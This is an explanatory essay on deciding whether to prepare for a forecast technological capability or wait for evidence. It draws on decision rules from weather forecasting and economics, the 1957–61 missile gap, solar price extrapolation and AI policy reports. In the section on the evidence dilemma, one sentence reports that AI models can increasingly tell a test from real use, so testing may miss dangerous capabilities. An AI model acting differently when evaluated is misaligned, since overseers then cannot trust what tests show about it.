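# Deciding when to act on a technology trend before the predicted capability exists

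## The choice between preparing early and waiting for evidence

A technology trend is a regular pattern in past measurements of a technology, such as the falling price of solar panels or the growing length of the tasks that AI systems complete. Forecasters extrapolate the trend to estimate roughly when the technology will gain a capability it does not yet have, such as breaking a cipher or completing a month of software work unaided. That date may be years away, so the people responsible for protecting against the capability have to choose between preparing because of the trend, which may turn out to be unnecessary, and waiting for firmer evidence, which may come too late. American defence planners faced this choice over Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Banks and governments now face it over quantum computers that could one day read their encrypted traffic, and safety researchers, funders and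 regulators face it over AI.

Meteorologists, economists and lawyers have developed rules for deciding whether to prepare early or wait for evidence, mostly without AI in mind. The rules depend on how likely the harm is, how large it would be, how much protection costs, how long it takes to put in place, and how much people would learn by waiting.

Suppose the parents of a two-year-old mark on the door frame how high she can reach on tiptoe. The marks have risen by a centimetre a month, and the latest is six centimetres below the latch of the front door, which opens on to a busy road. In this example, the marks are the trend and opening the door is the capability, which extrapolation puts six months away. A joiner can fit a higher bolt but has a two-month waiting list. Those two months are the lead time, the time between deciding on a protective step and having it in place and working. If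 the parents book the joiner now, before anyone has seen the child open the door, they take early action. If she then grows slowly or takes no interest in doors, the bolt was a false alarm, which means early action against a capability that does not arrive, arrives much later, or does less harm than predicted. If they book only on the day they discover she has opened the door, they take late action and live for two months with a door she can open.

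If the trend holds, the parents have four months to spare and could spend them watching the marks. A growth spurt, or a chair pushed up to the door, would use up those months at once. They cannot sensibly wait for complete proof, because that would be an open door, and the child would then be in danger for the two months it takes to prepare.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this choice in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". Governments initiated the work at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio chaired it with guidance from more than 100 experts. The dilemma arises because AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society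 open to serious harm.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that measures taken early might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds that they might do harm and might become entrenched. This addition matters because a harmful measure that nobody can remove keeps doing harm, whereas an unnecessary one wastes only the resources spent on it. The 2025 edition was blunter than its successor about the danger of waiting, saying that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

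Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why evidence is slow to arrive, some of which will not go away with time. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and they keep much of what they know to themselves, partly for commercial reasons. Models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous capability. The best systems also improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so a legislature that waits for the evidence before starting will finish several generations of models later.

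Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that calls for more evidence deserve some suspicion. They argue that too high a standard of evidence leads to the systematic neglect of certain risks, and that industries have demanded proof before to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. The parallel is imperfect because researchers in 1965 could already count deaths from smoking, while a capability that is only predicted has not yet caused any harm to measure. Their proposal does not depend on the parallel, though. They want the first regulations to produce evidence by requiring companies and governments to identify and study risks, and they list 15 such aims.

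None of this settles how much evidence is enough. For that one needs a rule.

### The cost-loss rule

The simplest rule comes from weather forecasting, where its history goes back to the 1920s. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it for the users of forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF. Take a council that must decide each winter evening whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs an amount C, whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on ungritted roads, the council suffers a loss L. If no ice forms, leaving the roads alone costs nothing. Now consider all the evenings on which the probability of ice is p. Gritting costs C on each of them. Not gritting costs L on a fraction p of them and nothing on the rest, which averages out at p × L. Gritting is therefore cheaper whenever C is less than p × L, or, dividing by L:

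**act when p > C/L**

If gritting costs a council a tenth of what it would lose from ice on untreated roads, it should grit whenever the chance of ice exceeds 10%. Palmer and Richardson use the same ratio to illustrate this rule in *Decisions, decisions…!*. In practice, the ratio of cost to loss tends to be low. Richardson collects published estimates of 0.125 for gritting roads, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers, and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft.

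A council that grits its roads when the probability of ice is exactly 12.5% will find no ice on seven out of eight such nights, but it was right to grit on all of them. A decision to prepare should be judged by the probability of the danger when the decision was due and by the cost of protection relative to the loss it would have prevented, not by whether the danger came.

The rule buys its simplicity with three assumptions, and technology trends strain all of them.

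Comparing the expected results of preparing early and waiting assumes known probabilities. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, compare them with what happened, and correct any tendency to run high or low, so that a forecast of 20% comes true about one time in five. A particular capability arrives only once. Forecasters can test their skill on smaller questions, but they have no record of past arrivals to help them correct their estimate.

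It also assumes full protection, so that paying C removes all of L. If gritting prevents only half the loss, the council needs twice the probability to justify it. Few of the available AI safeguards come near full protection. Bengio and colleagues judge that no combination of them is perfectly reliable, which is why developers layer several.

It also assumes that the planner has only one chance to decide whether to act. For trends, this is the most important assumption, because a planner who uses a trend to forecast five years ahead can usually decide again next year.

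Richardson notes two further simplifying assumptions, that losses can be measured in money and that the decision-maker cares only about the average over many occasions. The second is reasonable for road ice, but much less so for a loss large enough to prevent any further occasions.

### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists studied the option of delaying a decision about whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract that a planner may develop now or leave alone, where development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain. Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument. A planner who ignores the chance to learn chooses between developed and wild land by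 comparing their average future benefits. A planner who expects to learn can leave the land alone and choose after seeing which benefit is in fact larger.

Suppose that developed land will be worth 50, and wild land either 90 or nothing, with even odds. On averages, development wins by 50 to 45. But a planner who waits will collect 90 in one case and, by developing after all, 50 in the other, for an average of 70. The extra 20 is the option value: what one gains by delaying a choice that is hard to reverse until more is known. In symbols, with B(0) for the future benefit of wild land and B(1) for that of developed land, and E for the average over what might happen, the option value is

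E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

which is never negative, since choosing after one knows cannot be worse on average than choosing before. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same quantity from business investment in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), where a firm considers sinking money into a factory and may do better to postpone. Fisher shows that the two accounts are formally equivalent. Postponement has value only because the firm learns something in the meantime, and what it learns has value only because it is still free to choose.

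Waiting can be the wrong choice even though its option value is never negative, because delay can also do harm, and for protective measures that harm can be large. Suppose a protective step costs 10, and without it there is a 20% chance of losing 100. The expected loss is 20, which is more than the cost of protection, so under the simple cost-loss rule the planner should act.

Suppose the planner will learn the truth in a year, before any harm is done. If a late start always works, the planner should wait. Waiting costs 10 in one case out of five and nothing in the others, an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 10 for acting now. If a late start works only half the time, the planner should act now. In the one case out of five where preparation is needed, waiting would mean paying 10 and still having an even chance of losing 100, so its average cost is 0.2 × (10 + 50) = 12. The two choices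 break even when a late start works 60% of the time, because 0.2 × (10 + 40) = 10.

| Expected cost | Late start always works | Late start works 60% of the time | Late start works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then protect if needed | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Never protect | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Waiting saves the cost of protection if the danger never comes, an expected saving of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the danger does come, waiting leads to whatever loss a late start fails to prevent. As long as a late start is worth attempting, the planner should act now if the expected loss from waiting is larger than the expected saving. The part of the catastrophe that a late start could not prevent therefore matters more than its total size, and that part depends on lead time. The more likely the danger, the more reliable a late start has to be to justify waiting. At a probability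 of 50%, with the other numbers unchanged, it would have to work nine times in ten.

Many disagreements over AI precautions come down to how reliably a late start works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The paper concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but it rejects waiting to observe severe harms before mitigating them. Yet it also defers risks that would need capabilities not yet on the horizon. Google DeepMind expects to foresee those risks in time to develop mitigations, as long as safety research speeds up alongside everything else. It is betting that a late start on the deferred risks will usually work, which is sensible if capabilities arrive gradually but a poor bet if they jump.

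Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that irreversibility can favour either waiting or acting early on pollution. Money spent on cleaner machinery can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but damage to an ecosystem may also be permanent, which is a reason to act. In his main example, a $2 billion policy would end the emissions of a pollutant and prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage, so it passes the ordinary cost-benefit test by $500 million. Waiting ten years is still better by $87 million, because by then society will know whether the pollutant does $10 or $30 of damage per ton each year. But if the pollutant disperses at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting at once is better by $162 million.

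Pindyck then returns to the original pollutant and widens the range of possible damage to between nothing and $40 per ton, keeping the average at $20. The advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. More uncertainty strengthens the case for delay because society has more to regret if it spends the money and the pollutant proves harmless. This is a serious objection to the argument that uncertainty is itself a reason for precaution, but Pindyck holds the average fixed. If uncertainty means that the worst outcomes are worse than anyone had supposed, and nothing on the good side offsets them, the average damage also rises, which strengthens the case for acting.

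Waiting seldom settles a question about technology completely and on schedule, as it does in the examples above. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) covers the more realistic case in which waiting brings only a better forecast. The organiser of an outdoor event on Saturday can cancel on Thursday for a fee of 10, cancel on Friday for a fee of 20, or go ahead and risk a loss of 100. On Thursday the organiser has to estimate the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to force a cancellation, and the chance of bad weather if that forecast is good enough to go ahead. If the first chance is 30% and the second is 5%, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 100 = 9.5, slightly less than the cost of cancelling on Thursday. If Friday's forecast is less reliable and the second chance is 8%, the expected cost of waiting rises to 11.6,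 and the organiser should cancel on Thursday. A planner who proposes waiting for better evidence should therefore estimate how good that evidence will be, which hardly anybody in AI policy does.

Some things cannot be learned by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means scaling the technology up. Waiting delays the benefits, while scaling up reveals more but risks making a dangerous technology permanent. A small trial is a middle option. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of how firms adopt AI, a firm chooses between full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

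The same reasoning applies to protection. The parents of the two-year-old could buy the bolt and drill the holes today, then leave the bolt in a drawer. In the numerical example, suppose that spending 1 on such preparations raises the chance that a late start works from 0.5 to 0.9. Waiting then costs 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 5, compared with 10 for acting now and 12 for waiting without preparing. Cheap steps that shorten the lead time are often the best option, but people debating whether to act or wait tend to overlook them.

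### Control, knowledge and precaution

The classic account of this general problem is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by the British scholar David Collingridge. Early in the life of a technology, society can control it easily but does not know what needs controlling. By the time the harm is clear, industries, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could have reshaped the whole industry with little trouble at that point, but it did not know what changes to ask for.

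The probability of harm becomes clearer with time, but a late start becomes less reliable. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. He advised favoring technologies and decisions that stay easy to correct, so that the inevitable mistakes do less damage. His advice applies equally to safeguards, because a rule becomes hard to change once it has acquired offices, specialists and firms that profit from it. Bengio and colleagues fear that premature action will cause this kind of entrenchment.

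The precautionary principle addresses this choice more directly. Under the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The cost-loss rule already implies this modest claim, since a probability well short of certainty can justify action. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to show first that it is safe.

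In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the stronger versions of the precautionary principle on the grounds that precautions carry risks too. A country that forbids nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that holds back a drug until its safety is beyond doubt leaves patients untreated. Applied consistently, the strong principle forbids the activity, a ban on the activity, and doing nothing. Sunstein argued that it appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The objection is decisive against a principle that counts only the harm a precaution may prevent. It does not refute the Rio version, and Sunstein himself allowed a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Whoever proposes a precaution should still count the harm it may do as carefully as the harm it may prevent.

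### RAND's advice on AI forecasts

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply these arguments to AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, an American policy research institute. (Language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, did most of the drafting, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They start from forecasts that differ widely and keep changing. As of early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years sooner than a survey taken a year earlier. Some heads of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data,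 still disagree. The forecasts therefore do not give planners a single value of p to use in the cost-loss rule.

A common way round the difficulty is to argue that preparing too little costs more than preparing too much. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, dangerous capabilities go into use without safeguards and regulation descends into chaos. If it comes in 2050, the early preparations have left behind trained people and ways of testing and monitoring AI systems, all of which are useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues take the argument seriously and then set out what is wrong with it. Resources spent on speculative dangers are not available for present ones. Premature rules favour large firms that can afford to comply, hinder open-source developers, and may cripple defensive uses of AI. These costs are spread thin and come late, and no one can count the inventions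 that nobody pursued, so they weigh too little beside a vivid disaster. (A run of false alarms can also use up the credibility that the next warning will need.)

The critics' strongest point is that the argument for preparing early has no natural limit, because anyone can defend any further expense by invoking a catastrophe. Under the cost-loss rule, if protection costs 10 and the loss would be 100, the threshold for acting is a 10% chance of the loss, and people can at least argue about whether the danger is that likely. If the loss would be a million, the threshold falls to one in 100,000, and no forecaster can tell a probability that small from one a hundred times smaller. The rule's answer then depends entirely on the number somebody chose for the loss.

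Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners first look for steps that would be useful in many different futures. For governments, these include building technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking capability trends, and setting up forums for international coordination. Other measures make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, make sense if AGI is close. Planners should state that dependence openly and revisit it as evidence comes in. This is good advice, but few people oppose steps that are useful in every future. The hard decisions concern measures that are expensive, slow to put in place, and worth having only if the trend is right. For those, a planner still has to weigh probabilities and lead times, as in the earlier examples.

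They also advise matching the timing of a measure to its field. Support for research and innovation should continue whatever the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but the systems needed to deliver it, such as retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, take years to build and have to come first. Security measures should respond to a model's demonstrated capabilities before it goes on sale. Security planners should also assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would do far more harm than starting a testing programme too early. The argument that acting late does more harm than acting early seemed hard to limit, but it is most convincing here, where it supports one fairly cheap kind of preparation in one field.

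Developers can wait for a capability to be demonstrated before adding a safeguard only if they can have the safeguard ready before the capability causes harm. Some AI companies try to ensure this with if-then commitments, which are promises made in advance that a model with a given capability will have a given safeguard. Sarma and colleagues also want concrete triggers, such as AI systems finishing software projects of several weeks on their own, but they want a trigger to start a reassessment rather than a fixed response. They observe that AI has already crossed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that no single crossing changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a threshold means when a system crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could specify beforehand. Someone who distrusts the planners will draw the opposite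 conclusion from the same history, that if every crossing leads only to a discussion, only a response fixed in advance has a chance of happening.

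## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961: a costly false alarm

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had flown an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States and that nobody could stop in flight. In October and November it put two satellites, Sputnik and a successor, into orbit from the same test range. In December, when American analysts forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union could have by the early 1960s, they had counted four launches from that range.

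The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a National Intelligence Estimate made jointly with the intelligence branches of the State Department and the armed services, predicted that trained Soviet crews would have ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. An intelligence chief on the Joint Staff objected that the first two Soviet launches were mainly rehearsals for the satellites, so flight tests of an actual weapon had not yet begun.

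A month earlier the Security Resources Panel (1957), better known as the Gaither committee, had warned President Eisenhower that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. The United States relied on the bombers of its Strategic Air Command to deter an attack, and missiles could destroy those bombers on the ground. The panel wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of 80. It priced its most urgent measures at $19 billion over five years, and further measures to protect civilians, including fallout shelters, at $25 billion. The defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

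The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have, which Bird and Bird give in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode. The forecasts from 1960 onwards count missiles on launchers, and the earlier ones count missiles with trained crews.

| Forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaither committee, November 1957 | no number, but a critical threat by early 1960 | none |
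| All agencies, 1957 and 1958 | up to 500 | none |
| Most agencies, February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Most agencies, June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **91** |

### What the factories could build

In 1957, analysts chose 500 missiles, a number they called arbitrary, as the size of a "substantial" Soviet force and asked how soon Soviet industry could reach it. They did not predict that the Soviet Union would have that many. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, since published by the State Department, repeated the exercise in 1958. According to a footnote, its numbers measure Soviet capacity and are not an estimate of probable requirements or stockpiles. The 1958 document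 also reported no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. In 1956 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. Air Force analysts had worked from the floor space of the Moscow bomber plant, assumed two shifts of workers and steadily improving efficiency, and added a second plant that did not exist. They also believed that the Soviet Union needed about 500 bombers to hit its American targets. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers on photographed aircraft and found that the plant was building bombers in batches of five, not ten. Kaplan argues that when the bomber forecast collapsed, the Air Force applied the same number to missiles. His evidence for a direct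 substitution is circumstantial, but it is plausible because analysts had chosen the number arbitrarily.

Politicians largely ignored the footnote. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future, and his critics took this as a prediction. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, explained that the analysts now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do. This was a better method, but Senator Lyndon Johnson, who was chairing the hearings, demanded to know why the standard had changed, and the administration appeared to many Democrats to be understating the threat to save money.

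In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the February 1960 estimate in the State Department's records, analysts judged Soviet goals partly by calculating how many missiles it would take to cripple the American bomber bases. They saw no sign of a crash programme, so they ruled one out and projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. Asking what Soviet generals wanted was better than asking what Soviet factories could build, but the analysts still had to guess the answer, and their projection was at least 35 times too high.

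The Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build very few of their first ICBMs. The missile flew well, but it was enormous, needed elaborate launch facilities, and ran on a fuel that crews could not keep in it for long, so the leaders preferred to wait for a smaller successor. Meanwhile, they built medium-range missiles. By September 1961, they had about 250 to 300 launchers for these, most of them within reach of Western Europe, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* in the State Department's records (1961). The Americans had reasonably thought that Soviet industry could produce hundreds of launchers, but they were wrong about which kind it would produce.

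### Rival readings of the same evidence

By August 1958 the CIA had counted six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, thought a missile needed at least 20 tests to be ready. The forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960 therefore implied many more than six tests, and he told Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, that the CIA was missing them. CIA analysts looked for the missing tests, found none, and gradually concluded that the forecast was wrong. A year later the total was 25, while a panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a 500-missile programme would occupy up to half a million construction workers, but nobody had seen any trace of them.

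By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, also among the State Department's papers, set out three possible Soviet programmes. The CIA's director chose the middle one, the Air Force the largest, and the Army and Navy the smallest, while the intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the Joint Staff expected something between the middle one and the largest. According to CIA notes from the following spring, the CIA's choice implied 150 launchers in mid-1961, the Air Force's 200, and that of the Army and Navy 50. All of them had access to much the same evidence, which included no confirmed launch site outside the test range. The Army's intelligence chief argued that this absence was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force thought that the searchers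 had not yet looked in the right places. Officers in the Strategic Air Command went further and told visitors that missiles were hidden in barns and medieval monasteries, a theory that could not be disproved by photographs showing no missiles.

Each service had money at stake. A large Soviet force would justify a large American force of bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would own, while a small one would leave more of the budget for the Army and the Navy. Lanphier's company wanted to sell Atlas missiles, and Symington hoped to beat the Republicans. The CIA had no weapons to buy, but its analysts wanted a role in military intelligence, which the services had kept to themselves.

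Discounting the agencies with most to gain was not a reliable way to find the truth. Kaplan reports that many officials dismissed the Army and Navy's low figures, which looked like a bid for funds. That forecast came closest, but it was still twelve times too high for mid-1961. An agency's interests help explain why its estimate leaned high or low, but only evidence of what was on the ground could show how large the error was.

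Secrecy made matters worse because analysts at RAND, who advised the Air Force, had seen only the Air Force's figures. When they tested whether their conclusions about the vulnerability of the bombers would survive a smaller Soviet attack, they assumed 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500 and thought this was a generous reduction. They did not know that other agencies expected about 50.

### The response and what it left behind

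After Sputnik, the American government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, by Bird and Bird's count, but Eisenhower refused most of what the Gaither committee asked for. He had sent an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the predicted Soviet bombers had not appeared, and the answer made him wary of claims of a second gap. He also had photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters. Because the flights were secret, he could not show his critics what he knew, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the charge that the Republicans had let the country fall behind.

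Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more than $1 billion extra for Polaris submarines, which fire their missiles from under water. Plans for Minuteman, a new land-based missile, also grew. Gresham recounts in an article for Warfare History Network that the head of the Strategic Air Command wanted some 10,000 Minutemen, ten times what the country eventually built.

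Some of this was easy to reverse. The Air Force could take bombers off alert in a day, and it retired its Atlas missiles by 1965. The United States withdrew its medium-range missiles from Turkey and Italy in 1963, though only after they became part of a bargain in the Cuban missile crisis. But the thousand Minuteman missiles stayed, along with the bases, crews and contractors that depended on them.

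The United States could not control the Soviet response. Khrushchev had encouraged the scare, boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, because the claim gave him some of the advantages of having the missiles. The bluff ended in October 1961, when the Americans announced publicly that they were well ahead. A year later he put medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to redress this imbalance. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers then grew to an estimated 1,527 by October 1972, according to an intelligence paper posted by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. It is hard to say how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one. Soviet leaders had wanted a large force since the 1950s, but hundreds of new American missiles are unlikely to have reduced that ambition.

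### The price of finding out

The U-2 could photograph a test range in detail, but each flight covered only a strip of a very large country. To show that the Soviet Union had few missiles, analysts needed photographs of nearly every place where missiles might be. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because he feared provoking Moscow. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down Gary Powers, who had been due to photograph a suspected missile base at Plesetsk, and the overflights ended.

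By then a replacement was well under way. In February 1958 Eisenhower had approved CORONA, a satellite that returned its exposed film to earth in a capsule. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *CORONA*, the first twelve missions failed and the thirteenth carried no film. The fourteenth, on 18 August 1960, photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. Over the following year, better pictures showed that many suspected sites held no missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, also reported that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They had still covered only somewhat more than half of the areas where launchers were most likely to be, but that was enough to rule out hundreds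 of them.

Lockheed had sold the CIA its first twenty U-2s for a little over $20 million. Historians usually put the cost of CORONA, all 145 missions over twelve years, at less than a billion dollars. Kennedy's March 1961 request for Polaris alone was larger than that, and the Gaither committee's urgent measures would have cost about twenty times as much as CORONA. The comparison slightly overstates the satellite's advantage, because photographs can't deter an attack, and if they had shown 200 Soviet launchers the country would have needed the weapons as well. But the first useful pictures arrived just as the largest weapons orders were being placed, and even a modest reduction in those orders would have covered the cost of the reconnaissance.

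The Gaither committee complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and urged the government to collect more, even at some risk. That was probably the most cost-effective recommendation in its report, but people who cite the committee for its alarm seldom mention it.

### Were they right to act?

In late 1957, those who wanted to prepare could make a strong argument that a real gap would leave little time. On the December 1957 timetable, the Soviet Union could have had 100 missiles by mid-1960, before CORONA returned its first picture. Nobody could have relied on the satellite to give warning in time, and it might never have worked.

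The cost-loss rule also supports them if spending the $19 billion had more than about a 4% chance of preventing a nuclear attack. That threshold assumes an attack would have destroyed only a year's American output. Defence took 8.5% of output in 1957, by the committee's figures, so a year's output was worth about $450 billion. The chance that the spending would prevent an attack was much smaller than the chance that the Soviet Union would build the missiles, because the Soviet Union would also have had to be willing to attack because it had them, but hold back if the Americans spent the money.

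The urgency justified some of the measures much better than others. Putting bombers on alert, spreding them over more airfields and improving the warning radar could all help within a year or two, and the first two also protected against Soviet bombers, which already existed. The new missiles that Kennedy funded in 1961 could not be ready until after the most dangerous period in the forecasts. The Air Force also considered more than the safety of its bombers when choosing precautions. It accepted dispersal and airborne alert, which required more aircraft, but resisted concrete shelters. Its officers objected that shelters might cost $10 billion and fail anyway, but Kaplan thinks the effect on the aircraft budget mattered more.

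The other defence is that the United States wanted some of these forces anyway. This is true of Polaris, which the Navy had begun work on before Sputnik. Missiles hidden under the sea made a surprise attack pointless however many launchers the Soviet Union had. The defence is less convincing for the number of Minuteman missiles. The size of the Soviet arsenal in 1972 doesn't justify that number, because the American build-up may have helped cause the Soviet one.

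Those who kept raising the alarm after the evidence had begun to weigh against it deserve the most criticism. Between February and August 1960, with the tests running behind schedule and no launch site found, the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700. In September 1961, even with the satellite pictures available, it still estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, twice the highest figure the other agencies would accept. Preparing for the worst was reasonable in 1957. But by 1960, a planner who still wanted to prepare on that scale should have been able to say what observation would persuade him to order less, and the Air Force did not name one in its published dissents.

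## Solar panel costs: extrapolation against expert judgement

The analysts who wrote of 500 Soviet missiles in 1957 had four test launches to go on. Solar panels are a fairer test of extrapolation, because almost sixty years of prices were available before the main tests of the method. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the 1956 price as $256 for each watt a panel could generate in full sunlight, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to 82 cents a watt. The decline since 1980 had been roughly 10% a year.

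### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Economists use a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls at a steady rate over time:

**cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)**

Here μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, so it is negative when the cost falls. For solar panels it is about −0.10, so a panel that costs $1 today should cost 37 cents in ten years.

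Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed a different law in 1936 after studying the cost of aircraft. Under Wright's law the cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far, doubles:

**cost = B × x^(−w)**

where x is cumulative output, B is a constant, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by 44% a year for thirty years, which means that it doubled every 1.9 years. If cumulative output grew at the same pace while prices fell as above, each doubling cut the price by about 17%. Ten years of such growth multiply output by 38, or a little over five doublings, and bring the $1 panel down to 37 cents.

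The two laws give the same forecast because output grew at a steady rate, but they have different implications for buyers. If prices fall with time alone, a buyer who can wait should wait. If prices fall because factories gain experience, and every buyer waits, output stops doubling and prices stop falling.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws, and several rivals, on the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and beer. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data available up to some past year, forecasting later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close behind. Output had grown roughly exponentially for almost all the technologies, which makes the two laws nearly impossible to tell apart. A later test, *How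 well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecasts were wrong, the other's were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. The data therefore support extrapolation but don't show why it works.

### How wrong an extrapolation should be

A planner needs to know the likely error as well as the forecast. Farmer and Lafond worked it out by treating the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by the steady amount μ plus an unpredictable shock n:

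**y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n**

A silicon shortage, for example, might raise the cost of panels this year. If the cost followed a fixed trend line, it would return to that line once the shortage ended. In a random walk, later changes start from the new cost, so the effects of shocks accumulate.

Suppose that the shocks have a standard deviation of K and that the planner estimates μ by averaging m past yearly changes. A forecast t years ahead goes wrong for two reasons. There will be t new shocks, and since the variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute tK² to the variance of the error. The planner's estimate of μ is also off, with a variance of K²/m. This mistake repeats every year, so after t years it is t times as large and its variance t² times as large. Altogether:

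**variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m)**

When the forecast horizon t is short compared with the length of the record m, most of the error comes from new shocks. When the horizon is longer than the record, most of it comes from the error in the slope, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. For solar panels K is about 0.15, which gives the following typical errors (one standard deviation, as a factor by which the price may turn out higher or lower than forecast).

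| Years ahead | 10 past changes | 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

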